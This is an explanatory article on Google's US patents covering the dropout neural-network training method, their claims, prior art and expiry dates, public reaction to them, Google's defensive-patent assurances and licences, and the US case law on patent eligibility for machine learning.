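# Google's dropout patents and the patenting of core deep learning methods

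## Dropout and what Google patented, 2012 to 2021

Dropout is a way of training artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current machine learning. It switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example. Five researchers at the University of Toronto, led by Geoffrey Hinton, described the method in July 2012. Google bought Hinton's start-up the following March, and a full US patent application followed in August 2013. The US Patent Office granted Google the first patent on 2 August 2016 and further patents on the same invention in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Dropout was by then a routine tool, and many researchers were alarmed to learn that Google owned patents on it.

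### How the method works

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A large network trained on few examples can match those answers almost perfectly and still do badly on new data, because its weights fit chance patterns in the training set. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, traced this problem, called overfitting, to units that become useful only in combination with particular other units. They proposed omitting each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with probability 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. Because the set of units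 present keeps changing, training favours weights that make each unit useful in many combinations.

Suppose four units output 2, 4, 1 and 3, and all feed one receiving unit through weights of 1. With nothing dropped, the receiving unit's input is 2 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 10. If a coin toss decides whether each of the four is dropped, one example might lose the first and third units, which leaves 4 + 3 = 7. The 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, or masks, are equally likely and give inputs from 0 to 10. Each unit contributes its value half the time, so the average input is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5.

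After training, the program stops dropping units. With all four contributing, the input would rise to 10, twice its average during training. Halving the outgoing weights brings it back to 5. In general, if *p* is the probability of dropping a unit, the program multiplies that unit's outgoing weights by 1 − *p*.

A common variant rescales during training instead, multiplying the output of every surviving unit by 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 in this example. The mask that left 4 and 3 now gives 14, and the average over all 16 masks is 10. The finished network then runs with its weights unchanged. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, works this way.

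Each mask produces a different, smaller network, and all of these networks share their weights. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks was already known to reduce errors, but it took much more computation. A network with *N* hidden units has 2*ᴺ* masks, and the full network with halved weights approximates their average in a single pass. Hinton and colleagues note that for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (a layer that turns scores into probabilities), the halved network gives exactly the geometric mean of the probabilities that all 2*ᴺ* networks would predict. For deeper networks, they relied on their experience that the two methods perform very similarly.

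Their experiments covered images, speech and text:

| Test | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (errors in 10,000) | 160 | about 130, or about 110 with 20% of input pixels dropped too |
| MNIST, starting from a pre-trained network | 118 | 92 |
| TIMIT, speech recognition | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% |
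| Reuters, documents in 50 classes | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Several of these were records in 2012, but some of the comparisons slightly overstate dropout's benefit. The figure of 160 is the best result others had published for a plain network, while the dropout networks also had a cap on the size of their weights and a very high initial learning rate, which gave a significant boost of its own. For the speech and photograph tests, the researchers tried many network designs and kept the one that did best with dropout. A design chosen for training without dropout might have closed part of the gap. The drop from 118 errors to 92 is a fairer comparison because both results came from the same pre-trained network. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), a longer journal article by the same five people, added computational biology to the list of applications.

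### From paper to patent

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others, for a limited time, from making, using or selling an invention in that country, even if they arrived at the same idea independently. In return, the inventor publishes a description of the invention. The claims, numbered sentences at the end of the document, define what others may not do without permission. Independent claims stand alone, while dependent claims add a condition to another claim and are therefore narrower. Before a patent is granted, an examiner compares the claims with the prior art, meaning whatever was public before the relevant date, and rejects claims to anything that was obvious or not new.

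The dropout paper appeared on the research archive arXiv on 3 July 2012. A provisional application, a first US filing that secures an early date but is not examined, followed on 24 December. The full application was filed on 30 August 2013 and led to the first patent, Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2016), *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network*. Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2019) and Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2021) have the same title and came from continuations, which are later applications that keep the description and date of an earlier one but contain new claims. The inventor listing in Patent Leaderboard's *Geoffrey E. Hinton* includes a fourth patent, which accounts of the case usually leave out.

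| US patent | Application filed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,406,017 | 30 August 2013 | 2 August 2016 |
| 10,366,329 | 28 July 2016 | 30 July 2019 |
| 10,977,557 | 26 July 2019 | 13 April 2021 |
| 11,829,882 | published 22 July 2021 | 28 November 2023 |

The publication date in the last row comes from USPTO.report's *Hinton Geoffrey E*, which lists an application with that title and date, very probably the one behind the fourth patent. US law allows a continuation only while an earlier application in the chain is still pending. Google filed the second application five days before the first patent issued, and the third four days before the second patent issued. Large patent owners commonly file this way, which lets them write new claims later with other companies' products in view.

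In most of the world, inventors who publish before filing lose the chance of a patent, because their own paper becomes prior art. US law gives them a one-year grace period. The dropout paper appeared 174 days before the provisional application, filed on Christmas Eve, and almost fourteen months before the full application. Only the provisional fell within the grace period, but a full application made within twelve months of a provisional can use the provisional's filing date for whatever the earlier document described. Without that date, the inventors' own paper would have been prior art against the full application.

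Europe has no general grace period of this kind. The dropout family includes an international application, PCT/US2013/077608, a single filing that preserves the option of seeking patents in many countries. PatSnap's *Geoffrey Hinton Patents & Innovation Profile* gives its publication number as WO2014105866A1, and the 2016 patent cites an April 2014 search report on the application. A search report is an early step and does not show that a European patent followed. Any European examiner would have had access to the July 2012 paper, which describes the core of the method in its first paragraph.

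### Who owned the rights before Google

The 2012 paper that introduced dropout had five authors, who all gave the University of Toronto's computer science department as their address. Google appears in the paper only as a funder, alongside Microsoft Research and the Canadian research council NSERC. Synced's *Concerns on social media over Google ML patents* (2019) gets both the date and the origin wrong when it credits dropout to a Google research team in 2014.

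Under the University of Toronto's inventions policy, attached to its *New Guideline on Recognition of Postdoctoral Fellows* (2017), the university and the inventor jointly own an invention from its creation. "Inventor" includes students who use university facilities. Inventors who want to commercialise the work themselves can ask the university to assign them its share. The university then keeps a free and permanent right to use the invention for research, teaching and administration, and 25% of the net revenue goes to university bodies. This text is an October 2013 revision of a 2007 policy, so the terms in 2012 may have differed in detail. It sets out general terms and does not record what the university did with dropout.

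Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, incorporated DNNresearch in 2012, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The university announced Google's purchase of the company on 12 March 2013, soon after Google had given Hinton's research group $600,000. The patents name a fourth inventor, Nitish Srivastava, whom the announcement does not mention, so his share may have reached Google separately. *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network*, a database entry from the patent-risk company RPX, lists five recorded transfers of rights in the first patent but does not name the parties. PatSnap lists DNNresearch as co-owner of some related filings on training networks across several processors. The rights to dropout therefore most likely passed from the inventors, with the university's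 consent, through DNNresearch to Google, though this is an inference.

Ruslan Salakhutdinov, the paper's fifth author, is not an inventor on any of the patents. US law treats as inventors only people who helped conceive what the claims describe, and a scientific paper can also list people who contributed experiments, analysis or writing, so his absence doesn't necessarily mean that anyone slighted him.

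### Claim 1, line by line

An ordinary training loop with dropout looks roughly like this:

```
1  data = load_examples()
2  net = build_network(layers=2)
3  p = 0.5                          # chance of dropping a unit
4  for example, answer in data:
5      mask = toss_coins(hidden_units, p)
6      hidden = layer1(example) * mask
7      prediction = layer2(hidden)
8      error = compare(prediction, answer)
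9      adjust_weights(net, error)
```

Claim 1 of the 2016 patent is a single long sentence. The term "feature detector" in it means a unit of the network. Its parts line up with the loop as follows:

| Words of claim 1 | Line of the loop |
|---|---|
| "obtaining a plurality of training cases" | 1 |
| "training a neural network having a plurality of layers" | 2 and 4 |
| units with "respective probabilities of being disabled" | 3 |
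| "determining whether to disable each of the feature detectors" | 5 |
| "disabling the one or more feature detectors" | 6 |
| "generate a predicted output for the training case" | 7 |

Someone infringes a claim only by doing everything in it, so a claim with fewer conditions covers more. Claim 1 has few conditions and does not require a particular probability, network size or kind of data. Claim 2 adds adjusting the weights (line 9), and claim 3 adds rescaling at test time, which multiplies the trained weights by the probability that the unit stayed on. The patent's abstract also mentions rescaling, but the claims set the legal boundary. Claim 1 as worded therefore covers both variants of dropout, and a programmer who rescales during training avoids claim 3 but not claim 1.

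Claim 9 repeats the same steps for a computer system, and claim 17 repeats them for a storage medium that holds a program. As worded, claim 17 covers a stored copy of training software that uses dropout, so it is relevant to people who distribute such software as well as to those who run it. Running a finished network with every unit switched on and no further training involves none of the steps in claim 1.

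Claim 1 of the 2021 patent describes the method differently, using two training examples. The program disables one set of units for the first example, enables them again, and then disables a "second, different set" for the second example, with at least one unit from the first set enabled. After training, the network must be ready for use with all units in all layers enabled. The word "probability" has moved to a dependent claim.

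The 2021 claim is therefore broader than the 2016 claim in one respect and narrower in another. A program that switches off unit 1 for the first example, unit 2 for the second and so on in fixed rotation fits the 2021 claim. It probably doesn't fit the 2016 claim, which requires a decision based on a probability, because nothing in the rotation is random. Some researchers leave dropout on after training and compare repeated predictions to see how much they vary. Training such a network fits the 2016 claim, but if nobody ever provides the network with all its units on, it doesn't meet the last condition of the 2021 claim. Ordinary dropout fits both claims, because with hundreds of units, two examples almost never have the same set switched off.

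Two related techniques help show the limits of the patent claims. The comparison below is an interpretation of the text, not a court's ruling. It is less certain because US courts can also find infringement when a product differs only insubstantially from the wording of a claim.

**Permanent pruning** removes units that seem to add little and never restores them. A program that prunes by the size of the weights uses no probabilities and does not decide afresh for each example, so it falls outside claim 1 of the 2016 patent. Claim 1 is harder to apply to a program that decides randomly for each unit, once at the start, whether to disable it permanently. Claim 7, which depends on claim 1, covers disabling the same units as for a preceding example. A dependent claim cannot be wider than its parent, so claim 1 must allow some repetition. Google could therefore argue that a single random choice,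 reused throughout training, is enough. An opponent would answer that claim 1 requires a decision based on probability for each example "respectively". The opponent's argument seems slightly stronger. Permanent pruning clearly falls outside the 2021 claim, because pruned units never come back on.

**Dropping single connections** sets individual weights to zero at random and leaves the units running. Both claims refer to disabling feature detectors, which the description treats as processing nodes that have weights. A single weight is not such a node, so the technique falls outside both claims as worded, unless the program happens to drop every connection from a unit at once. Dropping input pixels does not avoid the claims in this way, because claim 5 of the 2016 patent expressly includes the input layer among the layers whose units the program may disable.

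### The prior art and the expiry dates

The 2016 patent's list of earlier work includes all nineteen works in the 2012 paper's bibliography. The few additions include a study of neurons with unreliable synapses and a Sandia National Laboratories report on an artificial synapse that transmits at random. The examiner added one item, a 1997 article on pruning by Giovanna Castellano and colleagues. In the 2021 patent, the examiner also cited a second pruning method, from 2010. The Patent Office was evidently concerned with the comparison to pruning. Pruning cannot meet the conditions that distinguish the 2021 claim, which are switching units back on and finishing with all of them enabled.

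The 2021 list also includes Stephen Hanson's 1990 article *A Stochastic Version of the Delta Rule*, which is absent from the list in the first patent. Hanson made each weight a random quantity that the program drew afresh whenever the network processed an example, and training adjusted both its average and its spread. Like dropout, this method applies a different random disturbance each time during training. But Hanson's noise acted on weights and did not switch off whole units, so the article does not contain every element of claim 1 in either patent. It is harder to say whether the article made dropout obvious. Baldi and Sadowski, who analysed dropout mathematically, call the idea of injecting randomness into a neural network "hardly new" and point to work from the 1980s onwards. An examiner granted the 2021 patent with Hanson's article on file, which is some evidence that the article did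 not make dropout obvious, but a court could still disagree.

A US patent normally lasts twenty years from the first full application in its chain. The term does not run from a provisional application or a later continuation, so the basic expiry date for the whole dropout family is 30 August 2033. The Patent Office adds time when its own delays hold up the grant. Synced gives the expiry of the first patent, which has the plainest claim to dropout, as 3 September 2034, 369 days after the basic date. The 2021 patent received no extension and expires in August 2033. Both dates assume that Google keeps paying the maintenance fees.

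## Public alarm and Google's assurances, 2015 to 2020

Public alarm over the dropout patents rose in 2015, 2017 and 2019, usually after someone found Google's filings and wrote about them. In 2018 Google responded that it holds patents defensively. This was consistent with what it had told lawyers and judges for years, but a court could not readily enforce it as a promise. The promises Google put into legal form leave much of the ordinary use of dropout uncovered.

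### The alarm

In July 2015, about a year before the first dropout patent issued, a Reddit post listed six patent applications from Google. One was on dropout. The others were on:

- training convolutional networks, the usual networks for images, in parallel
- Q-learning with a neural network, in which a program learns by trial and error how good each possible action is
- word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers
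- classifying data objects
- generating extra training cases

Information Age's *Could Google's new patent push hamper the future of AI?* quoted a Reddit user called AnonMLresearcher, who wrote that "Google has just started an arms race." The user compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would do better if all held back. A company that files patents gains leverage over rivals that don't, and those rivals risk lawsuits they cannot answer. In the user's view, Google had broken the truce, so other companies would rush to patent their employees' ideas and researchers would guard their own more closely.

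Google's US patent applications on machine learning or neural networks rose from one in 2010 to 99 in 2016, and Facebook's rose from none to 55, according to Synced, which repeated figures from WIRED. But the field itself grew enormously in those years, and Google was not the first company to build up patents in it. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reports that Microsoft held the most US machine learning patents from 2000 to 2015.

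Other critics in 2015 objected to how much the applications covered. The blogger Mike James called the one on classification "ludicrous" and said it would cover any method of classifying anything. Information Age pointed out that Q-learning dated from the 1980s. These were fair complaints about the documents, but a pending application does not let its owner stop anyone from using the method, and examiners often make applicants narrow their claims. An application with an old method in its title may also claim only a new addition to that method. The international version of the dropout application had already been public since 2014.

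In 2017, after the patent was granted, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, warned that Google could insist that nobody else use dropout until 2032. The date was slightly wrong, apparently because EFF counted from the provisional application, but the legal point was sound. EFF most harshly criticised patents that apply a standard technique to a new subject, such as one owned by the food company Hampton Creek on using machine learning to analyse proteins. Its concern about dropout, which was a new training method, was that patents on fundamental techniques could fragment development and slow progress.

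Patent filings by DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had revived the argument by June 2018. The patent-law blog IPKat (2018) linked DeepMind's public emphasis on openness to its need to recruit academic researchers and to their "animosity" towards anything but open source. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben (2018), granted that Google had never been a patent troll (a firm that makes no products and makes its money by suing over patents). He wrote that Google's motive might be purely defensive, but that large companies could still use patents on well-known techniques against small companies that threatened them.

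At the end of June 2019, another Reddit post wrongly announced that the dropout patent had just become active. Louis Hénault, a lead data scientist at L'Oréal, tweeted "Seriously @GoogleAI ?" Analytics India Magazine repeated the mistake in its headline *Google Activates 'Dropout' Patent, Neural Network Engineers To Be On Alert?* A US patent takes effect when it issues, and its owner does not need to activate it. Synced checked the record and reported on 3 July that the patent had been in force since August 2016. A second dropout patent issued four weeks later.

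The correction showed that there was no new development, but the legal risk that had existed for three years remained. A lawyer told Synced that Google could wait until a company grew and then sue, which is broadly right. US law lets a patent owner claim damages for infringement that occurred up to six years before the lawsuit, and since a 2017 Supreme Court decision, a defendant cannot defeat such a claim merely by showing that the owner waited too long.

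In a September blog post, *AI and software patents*, Gordon (2019) doubted the defensive explanation and argued that the patents should never have been granted because everybody already knew about dropout. But textbooks that taught dropout after the filing are not prior art. Gordon asked better questions about enforcement, namely how Google would find out that a company had used dropout and how much the use would be worth if it raised a model's accuracy by 5%.

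Dropout is hard to detect because a finished network normally runs with all its units on and may show no trace of how it was trained. But Analytics India Magazine went too far in saying that nobody could prove its use. Companies publish papers and code that mention dropout, and once a lawsuit is under way, the court can order them to hand over their training software. The minimum damages for infringement are a reasonable royalty, roughly what the two sides would have agreed on beforehand. Other ways to reduce overfitting exist, so that sum would probably be far below the infringing company's whole revenue.

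### Google's reasoning

In July 2018 Tom Simonite reported in WIRED on the rise in machine learning patents. Spokespeople for Google and DeepMind told him the companies "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others" (quoted in Calvin and Leung).

Suzanne Michel, a senior patent lawyer at Google and a former Federal Trade Commission official, had explained the thinking five years earlier. In a talk at American University in April 2013, summarised in IPWatchdog's *Fixing the Patent System to Improve Innovation* (2013), she listed the cost of large defensive portfolios among the patent system's flaws. *Google: We Don't Sell to Patent Trolls* (Quinn, 2013) transcribes the discussion afterwards, in which Michel said that when everybody else is patenting trivial things, "you have to too." She called the result "mutually assured destruction" and said Google had tried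 to stay out of it and failed.

A phone maker with a patent on a touchscreen feature might consider suing Google. If the phone maker trains its speech recogniser with dropout, Google can countersue for damages and perhaps ask a judge to order the training to stop. Both companies would then face large legal bills and uncertainty over their products, so the phone maker may decide not to sue.

Michel's account closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma from Reddit, except that in her version the other companies defected first. Recent history supported her account. In 2011, Google agreed to pay about $12 billion for Motorola, largely for its phone patents. EFF noted that in the same year Google and Apple spent more on patent lawsuits and purchases than on research.

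Google also argued publicly for fewer software patents. In February 2014, six months after filing its full application on dropout, Google (2014) and ten other organisations, including Amazon and Facebook, filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in *Alice v. CLS Bank*. The case concerned a patent on settling financial transactions by computer. The brief called abstract software patents "a plague on computer-related industries" and asked the court to require that each claim be limited to a specific way of carrying out an idea.

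The two positions are compatible because a company can want everyone to give up such patents and still refuse to do so alone, which is how Calvin and Leung read Google's conduct. The brief is weaker evidence about dropout in particular. Google could say that switching off random units is itself a specific way of training a network. A critic could answer that claim 1 covers the idea for any kind of data and almost any network, which is close to what the brief complained about. Either way, Google used the brief to tell the court how it thought the law should treat everyone's patents, and the brief did not limit what Google could do with its own.

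### What the patents add to the paper

Goertzel suggested that Google might be protecting itself against Facebook or IBM patenting the same things first. For dropout, the 2012 paper already provided most of that protection, because once public it was prior art against almost anyone who later applied for a patent on the method. But until 16 March 2013 US law gave priority to the first person to invent, so a rival who could prove an earlier invention might still have filed in the months after the paper. Since then the paper has prevented others from patenting dropout itself, though they can still patent improvements on it. Applicants do cite the paper to examiners. The references of a later patent on training several neural networks, reproduced by USPTO.report, include both the 2012 paper and the longer 2014 article.

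Google deliberately uses defensive publication, which means publishing an idea so that nobody else can patent it. It owns and funds TDCommons, a website where its employees and about 150 other organisations post inventions that don't seem worth the tens of thousands of dollars a patent costs. According to the WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *This Tiny Website Is Google's First Line of Defense*, Google pays employees $1,000 for each posting, a tenth of what it awards those who seek a patent. If Google had only wanted to stop others from patenting dropout, it could have published the paper without seeking a patent of its own.

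The patents also give Google the power to exclude others, and so to countersue. They could help in bargaining as well. Calvin and Leung say that a patent-sharing arrangement with the Chinese company Tencent was easing Google's way into China. Laura Sheridan (2023), Google's head of patent policy, told the US Senate that Google held more than 27,000 US patents, so the four on dropout are a tiny share. But a countersuit requires patents that the opponent infringes, and a company that trains neural networks was more likely to infringe the dropout patents than most of Google's other patents. The dropout patents are also cheap to keep. The maintenance fees that Calvin and Leung list for a large company total $12,600 over the life of a patent.

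The threat of a countersuit does not work against trolls, because they have no products and train no networks. Gene Quinn, the patent lawyer who questioned Michel in 2013, raised this objection. She did not dispute it, and replied that Google keeps its portfolio "for competitor reasons." Google might therefore want dropout patents as a defense against Microsoft or Apple, but they would not protect it from trolls, which it has called one of the worst problems in the patent system.

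### What Google bound itself to

The spokespeople described an intention, but they did not define an attack, say how long the assurance would last or say what would happen if Google sold the patents. A defendant might still cite their words in court. Under equitable estoppel, a patent owner can lose the right to sue someone it misled into believing that it would not enforce the patent, if that person relied on the belief and would be harmed if the suit went ahead. A general remark to a magazine is weak support for this defence. Concern for its reputation probably restrains Google more, because a lawsuit over dropout would anger the researchers it wants to hire. BigDATAwire (2018) advised taking such assurances from Google, IBM and Facebook "with a large grain of salt."

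Google had already made a firmer promise about some of its patents. On 28 March 2013, sixteen days after the University of Toronto announced the sale of Hinton's company, Google launched the *Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge* in *Taking a stand on open source and patents* (2013). Under the pledge, Google will not sue anyone for developing, distributing or using open-source software covered by the patents on its list. The pledge also binds later owners of those patents. Google may withdraw it from anyone who sues Google over patents, who sues others over Google's products, or who has a direct financial stake in such a lawsuit.

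The list began with ten patents on MapReduce, a method of processing large sets of data on many computers. In August 2013 Google announced in *More patents in the service of open source* (2013) that it was adding 79 more on running data centres, which it had bought from IBM and CA Technologies. Neither batch could have included a dropout patent, because none existed until 2016. Google can add patents at any time, and the two announcements don't settle whether it later added one on dropout. Google says in its *FAQ* on the Pledge that it chooses patents carefully because some relate to technology that is still strategic for it. EFF had hoped in 2013 that companies would commit their whole portfolios to defensive use, and Google's selective list fell far short of that.

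The licence on TensorFlow, the deep learning library that Google released in November 2015, matters more for dropout. It is a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. Besides permission to copy the code, it gives every user free use of those patent claims that a contributor's code necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the library. TensorFlow includes a dropout function, and Google contributed the original library. A court would be unlikely to let Google distribute a tool for dropout and then sue people for using it as intended, although one could argue, on a very strict reading, that the library doesn't necessarily infringe a claim on training because it can be used without dropout. The licence also allows closed commercial products, so a company that trains a secret model with TensorFlow keeps the patent licence.

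Facebook developed PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, but cannot grant licences to Google's patents. PyTorch's licence contains no express patent terms. In October 2021 a Reddit user asked how Facebook could distribute the library when Google had patented dropout. Many people replied that the patents were only defensive, according to the Chinese-language article *谷歌接二连三申请AI专利,Pytorch该不该想想侵权的事儿?* by 王晔 (2021). The Pledge would suit this situation well, since Google says in its *FAQ* that it designed the Pledge for open-source software to which it has contributed little or no code.

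The remaining risk is that Google could sell the patents. Michel warned in 2013 that companies were selling patents they could no longer afford to maintain, and that trolls were buying them. Google told Quinn that it did not sell to trolls. Ron Katznelson, commenting on Quinn's article, found only 38 patents or applications that Google had transferred by then, all to companies with products of their own. In 2022, Google wrote in *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation* that it had sold hundreds of patents to smaller companies.

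In 2014, Google launched the LOT Network (short for "License on Transfer") with Canon, Red Hat and others, whichеase part of this risk. If a member's patent passes to a troll, the other members receive a free licence to it, according to Google's *Patent Programs*. Companies outside the network receive no licence, nor do members if the buyer is an ordinary company that makes products.

The table applies these terms to dropout. The column on the Pledge shows what would follow if Google had listed the patents.

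| Who | Pledge, if listed | TensorFlow's licence | LOT Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow user | Protected | Protected when using TensorFlow's own dropout code | No protection from Google itself |
| PyTorch user | Protected | None | No protection from Google itself |
| Firm with its own closed training code | None | None | No protection from Google itself |
| Anyone sued by a later buyer | Still protected if the software is open source | Still protected if the firm used TensorFlow | Members only, and only if the buyer is a troll |

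Listing the patents would help more companies than the table suggests. The Pledge covers internal use of open-source software even when a company has modified it or combined it with closed code. Dropout is used during training, which most companies do in-house. A firm could therefore train a model with PyTorch, sell it as a closed product and still be covered, as long as the product does no further training with dropout. Only a firm that wrote its training software from scratch and kept it closed would not be covered.

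TensorFlow's licence also weakens the deterrent that Google gave as its reason for holding patents. Under Apache 2.0, a user loses the patent rights by suing over TensorFlow itself, but not by suing over phones or search. A phone maker that trains with TensorFlow could sue Google over a touchscreen and still have permission to use dropout. Google can therefore threaten a countersuit over dropout mainly against companies that use PyTorch or their own code. Unless Google has listed the patents, those companies can rely only on the spokespeople's statement.

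## Enforcement and the law on machine learning patents, 2019 to 2026

There is no known lawsuit over the dropout patents, but the easily searchable records have large gaps. Since 2025, US courts and the Patent Office have diverged on whether a method of training a model can be patented. A dropout claim would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge on that ground. Google would still struggle to prove that a company had used the method, and to do so soon enough for a lawsuit to be worthwhile.

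### The public record

In April 2024, RPX's entry for the first patent of Hinton and colleagues listed no accused products and no petitions asking the Patent Office to reconsider the patent. Web searches also find no lawsuit over that patent. In early December 2026, the Stanford NPE Litigation Database's *Google LLC* page listed only one case in which Google accused another company of infringement, and that case concerned smart speakers.

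But the public pages of the Stanford NPE Litigation Database show only example cases, and they omit at least one other suit that Google brought against the same speaker company. Finding out whether Google has sued over dropout, or whether anyone has challenged the patents, would require searching federal court dockets and Patent Office proceedings for each patent's number. That search would still miss private letters demanding payment and licences that companies grant each other in wider deals. A sale of the patents might also go unnoticed for a while, because US law encourages buyers to record a transfer but does not require it.

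US patent owners must pay maintenance fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant, or the patent lapses. They can pay up to six months late for a surcharge. The grant dates give this schedule:

| US patent | Fees due by December 2026 | Next fee due |
|---|---|---|
| 9,406,017 | February 2020, February 2024 | February 2028 |
| 10,366,329 | January 2023 | January 2027 |
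| 10,977,557 | October 2024 | October 2028 |
| 11,829,882 | None | May 2027 |

Google has probably paid the fees, since they are small, but only the Patent Office's fee records would prove it. RPX's entry does not cover fees.

### Google against Sonos

Google's dispute with Sonos, a wireless speaker maker, helps show what Google means by holding patents "defensively". Sonos sued first, in January 2020, over patents on playing music in several rooms. Google countersued that June. In August 2022, Google sued again over more patents and asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of Sonos products.

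This was defensive patenting in the ordinary sense, because Google was responding to a company that had sued it first. But Google's response lasted years and included an attempt to block imports of that company's products. A firm that sues Google over something unrelated to machine learning should therefore expect Google to search its whole portfolio, including the dropout patents, for patents to assert in response.

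An older dispute is harder to describe as defensive. Motorola sued Apple in October 2010, before Google bought Motorola. Google inherited that dispute but chose to expand it in August 2012, when Motorola, by then its subsidiary, filed a new complaint against Apple. Motorola withdrew the complaint within weeks.

Google is far more often the defendant. The Stanford page has 81 entries in which someone accuses Google of infringement, including a few duplicates. In one machine learning case, Singular Computing, a Massachusetts start-up, sought $1.6 billion over AI chips, and Google settled just before closing arguments, according to Law360's *Google Settles Trial Over $1.6B AI Patent Claim* (2024).

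### Why a dropout suit would be hard to win

A finished network may show no trace of dropout, so Google would need to see the defendant's training code to prove infringement. A court would normally order its disclosure only after the lawsuit had passed its first stage, which requires a complaint stating facts that make infringement plausible. A research paper or public code that mentions dropout would probably be enough. If a company publishes nothing about its training, Google might have only a suspicion.

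US method claims are also hard to enforce against training done abroad. A company infringes one only if it carries out the steps in the United States, so a firm that trains its models in Ireland does not infringe claim 1 of the 2016 patent. US law lets patent owners act against imported products made abroad with a patented process. But in 2003, in *Bayer v. Housey*, the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, held that this rule covers physical goods and not information. A trained model is a set of numbers, so importing one would probably not infringe. The firm would be at greater risk if it kept a copy of its training program on a computer in California, because claim 17 covers a storage medium that holds such a program.

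A defendant would also challenge the patents' validity. One way is inter partes review, in which a Patent Office board decides whether earlier patents and publications show that an invention was obvious or not new. The challenger has to show only that this is more likely than not, while a court requires "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard.

This cheaper option has become harder to obtain. The Patent Office agreed to hear 38% of requests in the first part of 2026, down from 68% in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* (2026). The office now often refuses because the owner of an older patent has "settled expectations" that it will stand. Cook, Sloan and Johnson find that this is the most common factor in favour of refusal and that it depends heavily on the patent's age. Since 2025 the office has generally treated six years in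 force as long enough. The 2016 and 2019 dropout patents are already old enough by that measure, and the 2021 patent will be from April 2027.

A defendant might have to argue prior art in court. Stephen Hanson's 1990 article on randomly varying weights would be a natural choice of evidence. It would probably work better against the 2016 patent, which does not list it, than against the 2021 one, because juries may give more weight to evidence the examiner never considered.

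### Alice and the two-step test

A defendant could also argue that dropout is an abstract idea, which nobody can patent. Inter partes review doesn't cover this argument, but a judge can sometimes accept it at the start of a lawsuit, before the expensive exchange of documents.

The test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank*, the 2014 Supreme Court case in which Google filed a brief. A court first asks whether the claim is "directed to" an abstract idea, meaning that the idea is the claim's focus and not just one part of it. If it is, the court looks for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claim significantly more than a patent on the idea. The patents in *Alice* failed because they claimed an old financial practice, settling trades through a middleman, carried out on an ordinary computer.

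The Supreme Court decided *Alice* two years before the first dropout patent issued, so the *Alice* test for patent eligibility was already in force when examiners granted all four patents. That helps Google a little, but judges decide eligibility for themselves.

### Recentive: applying known methods to new data

The Federal Circuit first directly addressed machine learning patents in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.*, on 18 April 2025. Recentive's patents used machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which television programmes to show where. The court held them ineligible because they applied generic machine learning to new data "without disclosing improvements to the machine learning models to be applied". IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that the Federal Circuit limited its ruling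 to such patents and said that machine learning may well lead to eligible improvements. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 8 December, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

Recentive had weakened its own position by repeatedly conceding, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that its patents did not claim improvements to machine learning itself. Google would not concede this about dropout, which changes how a network learns regardless of the data. The *Recentive* ruling threatens patents like Hampton Creek's, on using machine learning to analyse proteins, much more than it threatens patents on new training methods.

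The opinion's reasoning about training reaches further. Recentive had argued that its models were special because the company trained them repeatedly and updated them as new data arrived. The court replied that such training is "incident to the very nature of machine learning". The Federal Circuit used the same phrase on 7 July 2026 in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc*, a case about patents on judging the fit of dental aligners from phone photographs. One claim required training on more than 1,000 images of teeth. The judges held that choosing particular training data did not make the network any less generic, and noted that the patents listed existing networks that would work.

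The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that the dental ruling does not bind later panels and leaves room for claims to a specific technical improvement. Dropout was not incident to the nature of machine learning in 2012, since people had trained neural networks for decades without it. Its later popularity is not evidence that it was routine when Google filed, though a judge might be tempted to treat it that way.

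### Desjardins: a new way of training

*Ex parte Desjardins* is a closer comparison because it concerns training itself. DeepMind applied for a patent on a method for teaching a network a second task without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of its ability at the first task. After the network learns the first task, a program estimates how important each weight is to that task. The program then penalizes changes to the important weights while the network learns the second task.

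In a simple version, the penalty for each weight is its importance multiplied by the square of its change. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1. Changing each by 2 gives a penalty of 10 × 2² = 40 for the first and 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 for the second. Training therefore leaves the first weight nearly where it was and mostly adjusts the second.

In March 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a US Patent Office appeal board upheld an examiner's finding that the method was obvious. The board also found the claims ineligible for a patent, an objection the examiner had not raised. It called them a mathematical algorithm for manipulating information and held that any improvement was only to that abstract idea. One of the three judges disagreed about obviousness, but all three agreed about eligibility. In July the board refused to reconsider.

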